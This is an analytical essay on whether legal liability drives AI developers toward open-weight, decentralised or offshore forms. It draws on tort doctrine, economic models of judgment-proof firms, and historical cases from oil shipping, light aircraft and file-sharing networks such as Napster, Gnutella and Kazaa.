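# Does liability push AI development toward decentralised, unaccountable forms?

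## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. A company that trains an AI model and runs it on its own computers is easy to sue because it has a name, an address, money and usually a record of what its users did. A recurring worry in AI policy is that such a company will respond to the threat of lawsuits by giving up the control that makes it easy to sue. It might publish the model for anyone to download, train it on computers that belong to hundreds of strangers, or run it from a country whose courts won't hold it liable. The harm would continue, and the victims would have nobody to collect from. File-sharing is the obvious precedent. After record companies sued Napster, which kept a central index of its users' songs, other programmers built networks without one.

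The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives the tightest version of the argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on the difficulty of proving which model was used. If a criminal uses an AI model to carry out a cyberattack, victims seeking damages from the developer have to show that this particular model played a part. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, the victims may be able to prove this from its logs. If the criminal downloaded a copy and ran it at home, they may never learn which model it was. A developer that cares only about damages therefore does better to release the model for download, even though that is riskier.

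Ramakrishnan adds that the incentive to give up control depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a defendant pays only for failing to take reasonable care, so a developer that picks the riskier release without a good reason also becomes more likely to lose in court, which partly offsets the incentive. Nothing offsets it under strict liability, where the victim need not prove carelessness. The stricter rule, which many legal scholars prefer for AI, therefore gives developers a stronger incentive to give up control.

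For this to work as a general account of where AI development goes, four things have to be true:

1. A liability rule makes central development more expensive.
2. Some other way of building or releasing the model then works out cheaper overall, counting lost sales as well as legal bills.
3. Capability moves there, meaning that strong models appear in the new form and not just hobby projects.
4. Once it has moved, no court can hold anyone responsible.

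The claim fails if any step in it fails. Liability costs might be too small to make any developer restructure its business, or a decentralised structure might save on damages but lose far more in revenue. The structure might attract only developers who were never near the frontier. A court might also still find someone to hold liable despite the new structure.

### Kinds of liability

Liability is direct when people pay for harm they did themselves, as a drunk driver pays the pedestrian he hits, and secondary when the law makes somebody else answer for that wrong. In many American states, for example, the pedestrian can sue the bar that kept serving the driver when he was visibly drunk. This example comes from *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on open AI models by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal. An AI developer is in roughly the bar's position when a user commits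 a crime with its model, but looks more like the driver when its chatbot talks a teenager into self-harm.

A victim suing for negligence must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which strict liability does not require. A shopkeeper who leaves a puddle on the floor all afternoon is negligent, because a reasonably careful one would have mopped it up. Under strict liability, the owner of a tiger that escapes pays for the harm it does, however good the cage was. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that frontier AI development should carry strict liability, as keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite do. American courts have not gone that far. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only form of liability in tort, the law of civil wrongs, that clearly applies to AI developers today. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable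 could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

The form of release starts to matter under products liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* describes this as a prominent kind of strict liability, in which a person injured by a defective product can recover from a commercial seller without proving negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer who publishes a model with no commercial motive almost certainly falls outside it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also concerns commercial software. The gap for non-commercial releases is real but narrow, because negligence law still covers them. Bryan Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) traces the belief that open source brings immunity from liability back to a discredited theory under which charities did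 not have to pay for the harm they caused.

The file-sharing cases come from copyright law, which has its own forms of secondary liability. Contributory liability applies to those who help someone else infringe. US courts long asked whether the helper knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that the helper must intend the infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a plaintiff can show intent only if the defendant induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Inducement means distributing a product with the aim, shown by words or actions, of getting people to infringe with it. Vicarious liability applies to a party that could supervise the infringer and profited from the infringement. A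 safe harbour protects parties from liability if they meet stated conditions.

Vicarious liability includes a control test, meaning a rule that makes liability depend on the defendant's power to supervise, change or stop what users do. Control tests matter more to this subject than any other doctrine because a developer can avoid liability under them by redesigning the product to give up that power, whereas strict liability, such as a tiger owner's, applies regardless of control.

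### Ways of giving up control

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, so the provider can watch for misuse, correct faults and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, avoid calling these releases "open-source AI" because many leave out the training data or the full code.

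Publishing weights is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that nobody can roll back all the copies or make sure they receive safety updates. Licence terms do little to restore control. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

Training can spread out too. Distributed training means training one model on computers at several sites, whoever owns them. Decentralised training is the kind in which those computers have many independent owners. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say that people confuse the two. The difference matters here because a company that trains a model across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, is no harder to sue than one with a single site. INTELLECT-1, by contrast, drew its computing power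 from many contributors. Kryś and colleagues use a stricter definition of "decentralised", which also requires that no central body coordinate the work. By their account, no training protocol had fully met it by mid-2025. Even INTELLECT-1 had an identifiable startup with investors behind it, Prime Intellect.

Offshore hosting means running a service, with its technology unchanged, from a place whose courts or regulators are unlikely to act against it. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, imagines a firm that wants to sell election disinformation made with an unguarded text model. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from Ireland, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. This hypothetical case is modelled on shipping, where owners have long registered their vessels in Panama and Liberia to avoid stricter rules elsewhere, even though ships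 are much easier to find than software.

### Decentralised and unaccountable are different things

A decentralised system is not automatically unaccountable, though the claim tends to imply that it is. To tell the two properties apart, we can ask whether anyone can stop the system, whether a victim can identify its operators, and whether a court can bind them.

| Form | Can anyone stop it? | Can a victim identify the operators? | Can a court bind them? |
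|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model from a named company | Yes, the company can | Yes | Yes, up to what the company can pay |
| Open-weight model from a named company | No, copies stay in circulation | The developer, yes; the people running copies, often not | The developer, yes |
| Anonymous service hosted offshore | Yes, whoever runs the servers can | No | No, unless someone unmasks the operator and a local court helps |
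| Peer-to-peer network with no coordinator | No single party can | Perhaps some members | Perhaps some members, each for a small part |

When a named company releases an open-weight model, the model cannot be recalled, but victims can still sue the company. An anonymous offshore service is highly centralised, with a single operator who can shut it down, but victims cannot find that operator. A rule that drove developers from hosting to open weights would take away society's ability to stop a bad model, while one that drove them into hiding would deprive victims of compensation, and these losses call for different remedies.

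Systems also differ in how hard they are to stop. Kryś and colleagues note that running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large clusters that few can afford, so a government could intervene at those clusters even after the weights are public. A true peer-to-peer network might remove that option as well.

Central developers are also partly unaccountable for very large harms. A defendant is judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay what a court awards, and every AI company is judgment-proof for a large enough disaster. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets below a trillion dollars that can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose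 the safer release, because it would lose all its assets in either disaster. Under negligence, it at least has a chance of avoiding payment if it was careful. For harms on this scale, a central developer would therefore gain less from publishing its weights than the claim implies.

### What else a developer might do

A developer facing liability can give up control of its system, but it has other options that are often easier. It can take more care, which is the purpose of liability. Calo expects negligence law to push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists ways a developer can demonstrate due care. One is to keep the ability to limit harm after release, which counts against the claim because publishing the weights gives up most of that ability.

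*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023) proposed compulsory insurance for developers who publish weights, along with liability for damage above a set number of deaths or amount of money. Under that rule, publishing weights would expose developers to these costs rather than help them avoid them. Ramakrishnan is less hopeful about insurance because a general-purpose model can be misused in so many ways that cover is hard to arrange.

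A developer could also withhold its model, entirely or in part. Nussbaum recalls that OpenAI temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy over regulatory questions, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably forced some useful vaccines off the market. A developer could also train a chatbot not to discuss medicine doses, or sell to businesses but not to the general public. It could even keep its best model for internal use, which is as centralised as development can be but falls outside products liability because that requires a sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan adds that a company may test its models less, because test results can become evidence against it. This response is harder to see from outside, and it makes the company less accountable without decentralising development.

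Some opponents of developer liability predict the opposite of the claim. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted on Willison's weblog (2024), argued that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create general-purpose tools if creators are liable for misuse. a16z, a venture capital firm with a financial stake in the answer, makes the same prediction in *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, and adds that the surviving developers would cap features and restrict who may use them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* predicts that precautionary rules will discourage open models in particular. If these writers are right, liability leaves fewer open models. The claim and the opposite prediction could each be true of different developers, but only one can describe the main effect on any one group.

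### Telling liability apart from other causes

Displacement is the movement of an activity to another form, actor or country in response to a rule. Many developers have published weights or spread out their training, but it is hard to establish in each case whether a liability rule made them do it.

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A developer that published its weights before anyone had threatened to sue was not trying to escape a lawsuit. Publishing before a rule takes effect is weaker evidence against liability as a motive, because companies follow draft bills and pending cases and may act early. Comparing developers covered by a rule with those it did not cover is more useful. If both groups made the same change at the same time, the rule probably explains little. Clean comparisons are rare in AI because most large developers serve customers in many countries, and few are entirely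 exempt from any major rule.

The reasons developers give are another kind of evidence, and many have nothing to do with liability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) names competition with a few dominant firms, access for developing regions, and a wider say in how people govern AI. Ramakrishnan mentions a more commercial reason, "commoditizing the complement", which means giving away one product so that people buy more of another. For distributed training, the reason is largely electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is very hard to supply at one site. Splitting a training run can also help a developer stay under a regulatory threshold that counts FLOP, the arithmetic operations used in training, but that evades regulation rather than liability. Public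 statements deserve some suspicion, though, because no company's lawyers would let it announce that it had published a model to frustrate plaintiffs. Internal messages that come out in court are therefore much stronger evidence than blog posts.

The last test is how much the developer gave up by making the move. A developer that wins customers by publishing its weights has a reason to do so without legal pressure. One that gives up hosting revenue, or settles for a weaker model, probably felt some pressure, and the size of the loss gives a rough idea of how much. Kryś and colleagues found that in mid-2025 models from decentralised training still scored below others of similar size, so choosing that method meant a loss of this kind.

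## How liability changed firms before file-sharing, 1980s to 2002

Economists were studying how firms escape liability well before anyone sued a software company over its users. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) set out the standard model of judgment-proof defendants, who can't pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how that person behaves.

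This distorts the decision whether to take up a dangerous activity. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The plant is worth building for society only if its benefit exceeds the cost of taking care plus the expected harm, which is the chance of an accident times the damage. The utility makes the same calculation but uses its own assets instead of the damage. If there is a 1% chance of a $2 billion accident, the expected harm is $20 million, but the utility counts only 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, and may build a plant that isn't worth its risk.

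The cap also leads firms to take less care, though the effect is smaller under negligence. Under that rule, a firm whose assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm will still find full care worth the cost. Under strict liability, care only lowers the firm's chance of losing everything, and in Shavell's model a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

Insurance alone does not solve this. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000, they would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, so that firms must count the whole expected harm before they start. But if the insurer cannot observe how careful its customers are, full cover leaves them no financial reason to take care. Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to someone richer who can control the injurer, such as an employer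 or a parent company.

Legal scholars call one version of this gatekeeper liability. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly profited from, but might have prevented. Examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper can stop the wrong by refusing to cooperate, but only if the wrongdoer needs that cooperation. A company that must publish audited accounts needs an auditor, though it can look for a lax one. A client whose lawyer refuses to file an abusive lawsuit can try another, so Gilson (1990) asked whether clients would allow lawyers to be gatekeepers.

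Wrongdoers can bypass a gatekeeper most easily when they can do its job themselves or buy the same service from someone the law can't reach. The provider of a hosted AI model is a gatekeeper, but users can bypass it if they can download a comparable model.

### Small firms and oil tankers

Shavell took a firm's assets as given, but a large company can arrange for a poor one to do its dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that American companies were doing so. They focused on hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. By then, a small firm may have paid out its profits and closed, leaving sick workers nothing to collect.

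Ringleb and Wiggins used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to explain how many small firms entered different parts of the US economy between 1967 and 1980. Liability rules changed in the early 1970s. They linked this change to substantial shifts in small-firm entry in risky sectors, and estimated that the incentive to evade liability had raised the number of small corporations in the whole economy by roughly 20%.

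That is a very large effect, and the evidence is indirect. A count of new firms doesn't show that a big company spun them off, or that they took over its hazardous work. The federal government also set up its workplace-safety and environmental agencies in 1970, and small firms may have found their rules easier to avoid. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study of toxic pollution, compared American states that introduced strict liability for polluters at different times. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution influences which states adopt it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown, so a count of new firms could miss a shift of dangerous work to firms with little to lose.

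Oil shipping is a more direct test because the records show who carried the oil. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised federal liability limits and let states set their own. All 23 coastal states did, 20 of them with no limit on corporate liability. Tanker owners and journalists predicted that the major oil companies would hand their shipping to small operators with old ships and few assets. According to Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, the opposite seems to have happened.

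Brooks used US Army Corps of Engineers records to measure how much crude oil roughly 20 major companies themselves carried between American ports.

| Year | Majors' share of crude shipped by water | Carried by the majors (million tons) | Carried by others (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 28% | 55.5 | 143.7 |
| 1989 | 29% | 52.4 | 129.4 |
| 1990 | 62% | 109.5 | 66.7 |
| 1991 | 64% | 110.3 | 60.9 |
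| 1996 | 67% | 85.5 | 42.6 |

Britain had similar liability rules before 1990 and did not change them. The majors' domestic tanker shipments in Britain rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year, while their American tanker shipments rose by 114% and stayed far above the old level. A study for the US Department of Energy found almost no change in the American business of 25 of the best-known independent companies, so the independents had not abandoned the market and forced the majors to step in.

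Brooks explains the result with a small model. A job is worth 100 without an accident and 0 with one, and an accident causes damage of 1,000. Careful work costs 10 and carries a 1% risk of an accident, while careless work costs 2 and carries a 2% risk. A rich company doing the job itself would choose careful work and expect a profit of 79. A contractor with assets of 500 would choose careless work because it could pay for only half the damage, and the two firms together would expect a profit of 86. Contracting out is therefore more profitable, but the victims of an accident bear the other half of the damage.

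Now suppose that a court might make the rich company pay whatever the contractor can't. The contractor's carelessness then costs the company money too, so the company prefers contracting out only if the chance of such a ruling is below 70%. If the damage doubles to 2,000, the threshold drops to about 57%. Brooks concludes that whenever there is some chance of vicarious liability, larger damages mean less contracting out. The example doesn't fully support this, because on these numbers the threshold never drops below 50%, so a company with a 40% chance of having to pay would prefer the contractor however large the damage.

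There are also reasons for caution about the shipping figures. President Bush signed the Act in August 1990. If the majors had kept their 1989 share until then, and shipments were spread evenly over the year, they could not have reached 62% for 1990 even by carrying every remaining barrel. Their share must have started rising before the Act, perhaps in response to the spill or to new state laws, unless part of the jump comes from how operators reported their voyages. The majors' share of the American tanker fleet hardly changed at first, but rose from 30% to 42% between 1990 and 1996.

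The majors tried to limit their exposure in other ways. Many moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon Shipping became SeaRiver. Exxon cited the Act as one reason for the new name but denied trying to avoid liability. Texaco took its name off 31 tankers, and Ashland and Marathon sold their Great Lakes tanker businesses. Brooks counts subsidiaries as part of the majors, so the rise in the majors' share is compatible with an effort to shield the parent companies' assets. But a subsidiary does not reliably protect its parent. A court held Exxon criminally responsible for its shipping subsidiary on the theory that Exxon controlled it.

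Brooks disagrees with Ringleb and Wiggins about what a company normally does when liability rises. Ringleb and Wiggins argue that it sheds the dangerous work. Brooks regards that as a special case, since a company that may have to pay for a careless contractor can do better by keeping the work and supervising it. Much of the disagreement comes from the hazards they studied. Brooks studied oil spills, which are visible at once, and investigators can usually tell whose ship and whose oil it was. Ringleb and Wiggins studied hazards such as diseases that appear 20 years after exposure, which gives a firm time to dissolve before it is sued. But Brooks cannot say how much of the change in shipping came from larger damages and how much from the greater chance of being held liable for a contractor, because both rose after the spill.

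### Light aircraft and home-built kits

Contractors are still companies, with managers and addresses. American light aircraft are a closer parallel to open-weight AI, because many customers built their own when the factories cut production. Manufacturers shipped 18,000 general aviation aircraft (those used for civil flying other than by the airlines) in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Cessna and Beech closed most of their production lines for planes with a single piston engine, and Piper went into bankruptcy.

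The manufacturers blamed lawsuits. A study for their trade association found that the industry's annual spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The three big makers of single-engine planes put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 per plane. According to Econlib, an economics website, victims or their families sued aircraft companies after 90% of crashes, though pilot error caused 85% of accidents. Makers could also be sued over planes more than 40 years old, a risk that AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) calls a long liability tail.

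The liability cost per new plane makes the case look stronger than it is. Much of that cost came from lawsuits over planes already flying, which Cessna would have had to defend whether or not it built another. As production fell, the same cost was divided among fewer new planes, so the figure per plane rose. The decision to build one more plane should have reflected the expected cost of future lawsuits over that plane, which was probably lower than the per-plane figure.

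Several other things were going wrong at the same time, and they fit the record to different degrees:

- **Fuel:** Higher fuel prices discouraged some would-be pilots. But the oil prices in Brooks's data show that refiners paid $34 a barrel in 1981 and under $15 in 1986, and aircraft production did not recover. Fuel may have helped start the slump, but it can't explain why the slump lasted.
- **Used planes:** The factories had sold thousands of single-engine planes a year in the 1970s and early 1980s. These could fly for 30 years or more, and new models offered no important advances, so buyers had little reason to pay for one. Personal and instructional flying grew in the mid- and late 1980s while new sales stayed low, which is what one would expect if pilots were flying older planes.
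- **The economy:** Recessions in 1980 and 1981–82 coincided with the steepest fall in sales, and Congress repealed a tax credit that had made planes cheaper for businesses.
- **Interest in flying:** The number of student pilots fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to 96,000 in 1994. Dearer planes could account for some of that, but GAO's experts also thought people were turning to cheaper hobbies.

Strict liability for defective products dates from a California ruling in 1963, but aircraft production peaked 15 years later, so the rule alone did not halt production. The timing of the decline fits better with the later growth in the number and cost of lawsuits, which coincided with the recessions and the build-up of used planes.

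Congress then created a rough test of liability's effects with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 (GARA), which barred most lawsuits over aircraft with up to 20 seats, and their parts, once they were more than 18 years old. One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* reports an estimate by Cessna's general counsel that new suits had more than halved by 1997. Cessna reopened its single-engine lines in 1996, and the industry's shipments tripled to 2,816 in 2000.

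A strong economy helped the recovery. So did fractional ownership, in which several businesses share a plane, but that mostly involves jets and can't explain why Cessna returned to small piston planes. Liability is a better explanation for that decision, but a poor one for the full collapse, because shipments in 2000 were still only 16% of the 1978 level. Before the law passed, Cessna alone was promising more than 2,000 new piston planes a year, according to Aviation Consumer. The average price of a new piston plane also rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999. But GARA left manufacturers liable for a plane's first 18 years, so the modest recovery does not show what removing liability altogether would have done.

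The home-built planes came from kits, which companies had been selling since the 1970s. Plane & Pilot's *Amateur-Built Safety* explains that the amateur must do at least half of the construction, which leaves the kit company responsible for less of the finished plane. From 1989 to 1992, kits accounted for more new single-engine registrations than traditional factories did. The factories had shrunk so much that kits could have overtaken them with little growth of their own, so their lead doesn't necessarily mean that production moved from a few large manufacturers to thousands of garages. Kits were also cheaper, since the buyer supplied the labour.

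Kits did not lose ground after GARA reduced liability, as they should have if liability had been the main reason for building at home. NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, put amateur-built planes at nearly 10% of the general aviation fleet, and Flying's *Experimental Aircraft Safety* called them one of its fastest-growing parts. Amateur-built planes also saw significant growth over three decades in Australia, where American liability law does not apply, according to ATSB's *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2*, a report by the country's transport safety bureau. Liability may still have given American kits an early push by making factory planes more expensive. The move to kits reduced safety. In 2011, amateur-built planes were involved in 21% of fatal general aviation accidents in the United States, about twice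 their share of the fleet.

Cessna and Beech responded to lawsuits by ending production of most of their small planes, and other companies sold the kits for home-built planes. An AI developer could likewise withdraw a model without publishing its weights.

### When publishing pays

Shavell's condition for taking up a risky activity extends easily to a choice between several ways of releasing a product:

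payoff = revenue − cost − (chance of being held liable × the award, capped at reachable assets)

A developer that cares only about money picks the option with the highest payoff. It can also withhold the model, which here has a payoff of zero.

Take an invented developer with enough assets to pay any award in the example. Releasing its model costs $10 million either way. Hosting brings in $60 million and carries a 30% chance of liability. Publishing the weights brings in $15 million, from consulting for instance, and carries a 5% chance, because victims find it harder to prove which model did the harm. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, depend on the size of the award:

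| Award | Host | Publish, still liable | Publish, exempt | Best without exemption | Best with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 2.5 | 5 | Host | Host |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 5 | Host | Host |
| 160 | 2 | −3 | 5 | Host | Publish |
| 200 | −10 | −5 | 5 | Withhold | Publish |

Without an exemption, hosting is profitable if the award is below about $167 million. Publishing is profitable only if the award is below $100 million, because it earns too little to cover a 5% chance of a larger one. Above $180 million, publishing loses less than hosting, but both lose money, so the developer does best to withhold the model. Publishing is therefore never the best choice, even though it cuts the chance of liability by five-sixths.

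Some laws exempt certain open releases. If published weights are exempt, publishing earns the developer $5 million whatever the award, which is more than hosting earns once the award exceeds $150 million. Liability makes hosting less attractive with or without the exemption, but on these numbers the developer publishes only if the law exempts published weights.

The result also depends on how much a court could take from the developer. If that were only $100 million, hosting would always earn at least $20 million, and the developer would keep hosting however large the award and whether or not published weights were exempt.

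Very weak enforcement can have the same effect as an exemption. Even without an exemption, publishing would be the best choice for awards between about $161 million and $250 million if it carried a 2% chance of liability. In this example, this happens only when the chance of liability is below 3%. The chance could well be that low for a cyberattack that victims cannot trace to any particular model, which is the case Ramakrishnan worries about.

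## Court rulings and file-sharing design, 1984 to 2005

American copyright law offered file-sharing programmers an exemption similar to the one that made publishing worthwhile in the example above. A company that sold a copying machine and had no further involvement with the buyer was fairly safe from liability, whatever the buyer copied, but a company that ran a copying service was not. From 2000 onwards, programmers tried to make file-sharing look less like a service and more like a machine that had been sold.

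### Sony and the video recorder

The protection for machines comes from *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the Betamax home video recorder. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 because people were taping their films and programmes off the air. They wanted damages and an order forcing Sony either to stop sales or to build recorders that could not copy protected broadcasts. An appeals court sided with the studios, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4.

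Both sides surveyed Betamax owners and found that most recorded a programme to watch it once at a more convenient time and then erased it. The Court regarded this use as lawful. Even in the studios' survey, 75% of owners used the machine this way at least half the time. The Court held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "merely capable of substantial noninfringing uses". *In re Aimster & MGM, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (Miles, 2004) explains that the justices borrowed this idea from patent law, which does not let the owner of a patented process control the sale of ordinary goods that have other uses. Miles mentions a real patent on exercising a cat with a beam of light, which does not let its owner control who sells flashlights.

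The justices also found that Sony could not control what its customers did, because its only contact with them came at the moment of sale. Sony did not have to change the machine, and makers of other copying devices could rely on the same rule. Courts later applied it to an MP3 player with little controversy, according to Miles. But the opinion's wording was open to dispute. One sentence protected products that are widely used for lawful purposes, while the next protected products that are merely capable of such uses. A product that people could use lawfully but mostly didn't would pass only the second test.

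### Napster's central index

Early music websites kept songs on their own servers, which made their operators direct infringers. MP3.com, the best-known example, lost in court in 2000. Napster left the songs on its users' computers. Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, treats this design as a response to the websites' legal and technical problems. The technical problems may have mattered more. Popular sites were hard to find and could not handle their traffic, and a startup that kept songs on its customers' computers did not have to buy storage for them. The ruling against MP3.com came after Napster's first release in June 1999, so it cannot have prompted the design.

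The steps by which a song changed hands are set out in the Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (2001), the ruling of the federal appeals court for most of the western United States:

1. A new user downloaded Napster's free program and registered a name and password.
2. The user put songs in a folder. When the user logged in, the program checked the format of the files and sent their names to Napster's servers. The music itself stayed where it was.
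3. The servers combined the names from everyone online into a single index, which changed as people came and went.
4. Someone else typed in an artist or title, and a server sent back the matching file names.
5. When that person picked a song, the server passed on the internet address of the computer that held it. The two computers then connected directly and copied the file.

Napster's computers handled every search, but the music files did not pass through them. Eighteen record companies sued Napster in December 1999. In July 2000 a district court ordered it to stop helping people copy the companies' music, and in February 2001 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of that order. The evidence suggested that as many as 87% of the files on the system were under copyright.

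Fred von Lohmann (2006), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, summarises the court's reasons. On contributory liability, the court accepted that the Sony ruling prevented it from assuming Napster knew of infringement just because people could use the technology to infringe. But internal emails and a list of 12,000 infringing files sent by the record industry showed that Napster had specific knowledge. Napster also contributed materially by providing the "site and facilities" for infringement, much as a flea market owner does for traders who sell pirated records.

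Vicarious liability does not require knowledge, so supervision and profit were enough. The free music attracted the users who made Napster valuable, and the company could block any of them. Napster reserved the right on its website to close accounts and regularly did so. According to EFF (2001), the court treated this power as evidence of control and held that Napster had to use it "to its fullest extent". Sony's defence did not apply to vicarious liability, so Napster's lawful uses did not protect it.

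Napster's design also made it ineligible for a safe harbour that Congress had created in 1998 for companies that merely transmit other people's data. The district court ruled that the safe harbour covered only traffic passing through a company's own network, and Napster's users sent songs directly to each other. Keeping the music off its servers had, however, protected Napster from direct infringement claims.

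The appeals court required Napster to police its service only "within the limits of the system", which at first meant searching an index of file names that users had chosen. Napster added filters that looked for titles and for the sound of particular recordings, but they never worked well enough to satisfy the district judge. Napster shut down while still improving the filters and went bankrupt before a trial.

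### Gnutella and the end of the index

Programmers could infer from the Sony and Napster rulings that designing software that gave them less control over its users would reduce their liability. Sony could do nothing about a recorder after selling it, while Napster could cut off a user at any time. Similarly, older copyright cases had held dance halls liable when the bands they hired played music without permission, but had not held landlords liable for what their tenants did. Napster's duty to police extended only as far as its system, so a programmer who built a smaller system would have less to police. Removing the server would eliminate almost all of the duty.

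Gnutella took this furthest. Justin Frankel and Tom Pepper, programmers at an AOL subsidiary, released it in March 2000. AOL stopped the project, and open-source volunteers took it over. Whatever AOL's reasons, the work passed from a rich company that record labels could easily have sued to people with much less to lose.

A Gnutella user's computer sent each search to the few other computers it was connected to. They checked their own shared folders and passed the search on to their neighbours, until one of them had the file. The only intermediaries were websites that offered the program and lists of addresses that helped new users find a first connection. Nobody held an index of what people were sharing, so it was hard to prove that anyone knew of infringement. There was also no one who could close a user's account, and no central "facilities" for a court to object to.

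Gnutella's design made searching very inefficient. If each computer passes a request to three others, seven rounds take 3,279 messages. Napster handled the same search with one request and one reply. In late July 2000, just after the district court's order against Napster, thousands of its users tried to move to Gnutella. The network crashed and was unusable for more than a month. Most commentators blamed the design, though Gene Kan, one of Gnutella's developers, blamed an add-on. Gnutella also had no way of dealing with users who took files without sharing any. A study in 2000 found that almost 70% of Gnutella users shared nothing, and that 1% of the computers supplied nearly half of all search results.

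Wu calls Gnutella a deliberate effort to avoid a lawsuit, and its poor performance supports him, since programmers who cared only about speed would have kept an index. Kan wrote that the record industry was making developers think about the legal side of their inventions, and that Gnutella now looked like a better idea than Napster. But Gnutella appeared three months after the record companies sued Napster and almost a year before the Ninth Circuit ruled, so its first version may have been a response to the lawsuit but cannot have been shaped by the appeals court's reasoning. The volunteers also had other motives, since open-source programmers often take on a problem because it is difficult.

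By 2003 nobody had sued a developer for working on Gnutella. Wu attributes this to its design. Its small size may also have helped, because record companies had much bigger networks to worry about.

### FastTrack and Kazaa

The biggest of these was FastTrack, which Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis created in late 2000, again before the Ninth Circuit's ruling. They wrote a program called Kazaa to use it and sold access to two companies, Grokster and StreamCast. StreamCast's program was called Morpheus.

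FastTrack brought back some of Napster's efficiency without its central index. The software picked out users with fast connections, many of them students on university networks, and turned their computers into "supernodes", which held the information other users needed to find files and make connections. A search went to a supernode instead of passing from one ordinary computer to the next. Because the index was now on users' computers, the company could neither read it nor remove anything from it. Central servers still handled registration and log-ins and helped users make a first connection, but they did not track which files people exchanged.

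In the summer of 2002, FastTrack had two to four million users online at any time. Gnutella had about 160,000 computers, even though its main developers had by then adopted a version of supernodes. When StreamCast left FastTrack for Gnutella after a dispute over its licence, users noticed that Morpheus had got worse. Most people who left Napster therefore chose a network that companies had built and that kept some central functions, rather than the most decentralised one.

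The companies also had more influence over their users than the absence of an index suggests. A 2002 Hewlett-Packard study found that Kazaa made it hard for people to see what they were sharing, and that many were unknowingly sharing everything on their computers. This helped the network, which needed files. Some Gnutella programs refused requests from people who shared nothing. Wu points out that such features might make developers easier to sue, because the features suggest control. The law thus gave developers a reason to leave out rules that would have improved their networks.

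Decentralising gave file-sharing companies a cheaper way to deal with copyright law, but it brought in little money and was not clearly profitable. Kazaa relied on pop-up advertising and admitted that this would not pay for further development, so it planned to sell the unused computing power of its users' machines. Wu counts about 58 file-sharing programs released between 1999 and 2002, of which only four or five had lasting significance.

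Kazaa and Grokster also tried to put themselves out of reach by hosting offshore. Grokster kept its servers on Nevis, in the Caribbean. Kazaa's parent company was incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with no copyright law. Its servers were in Denmark, its software came from Estonia and it had registered its web address in Australia. Only StreamCast was based in the United States.

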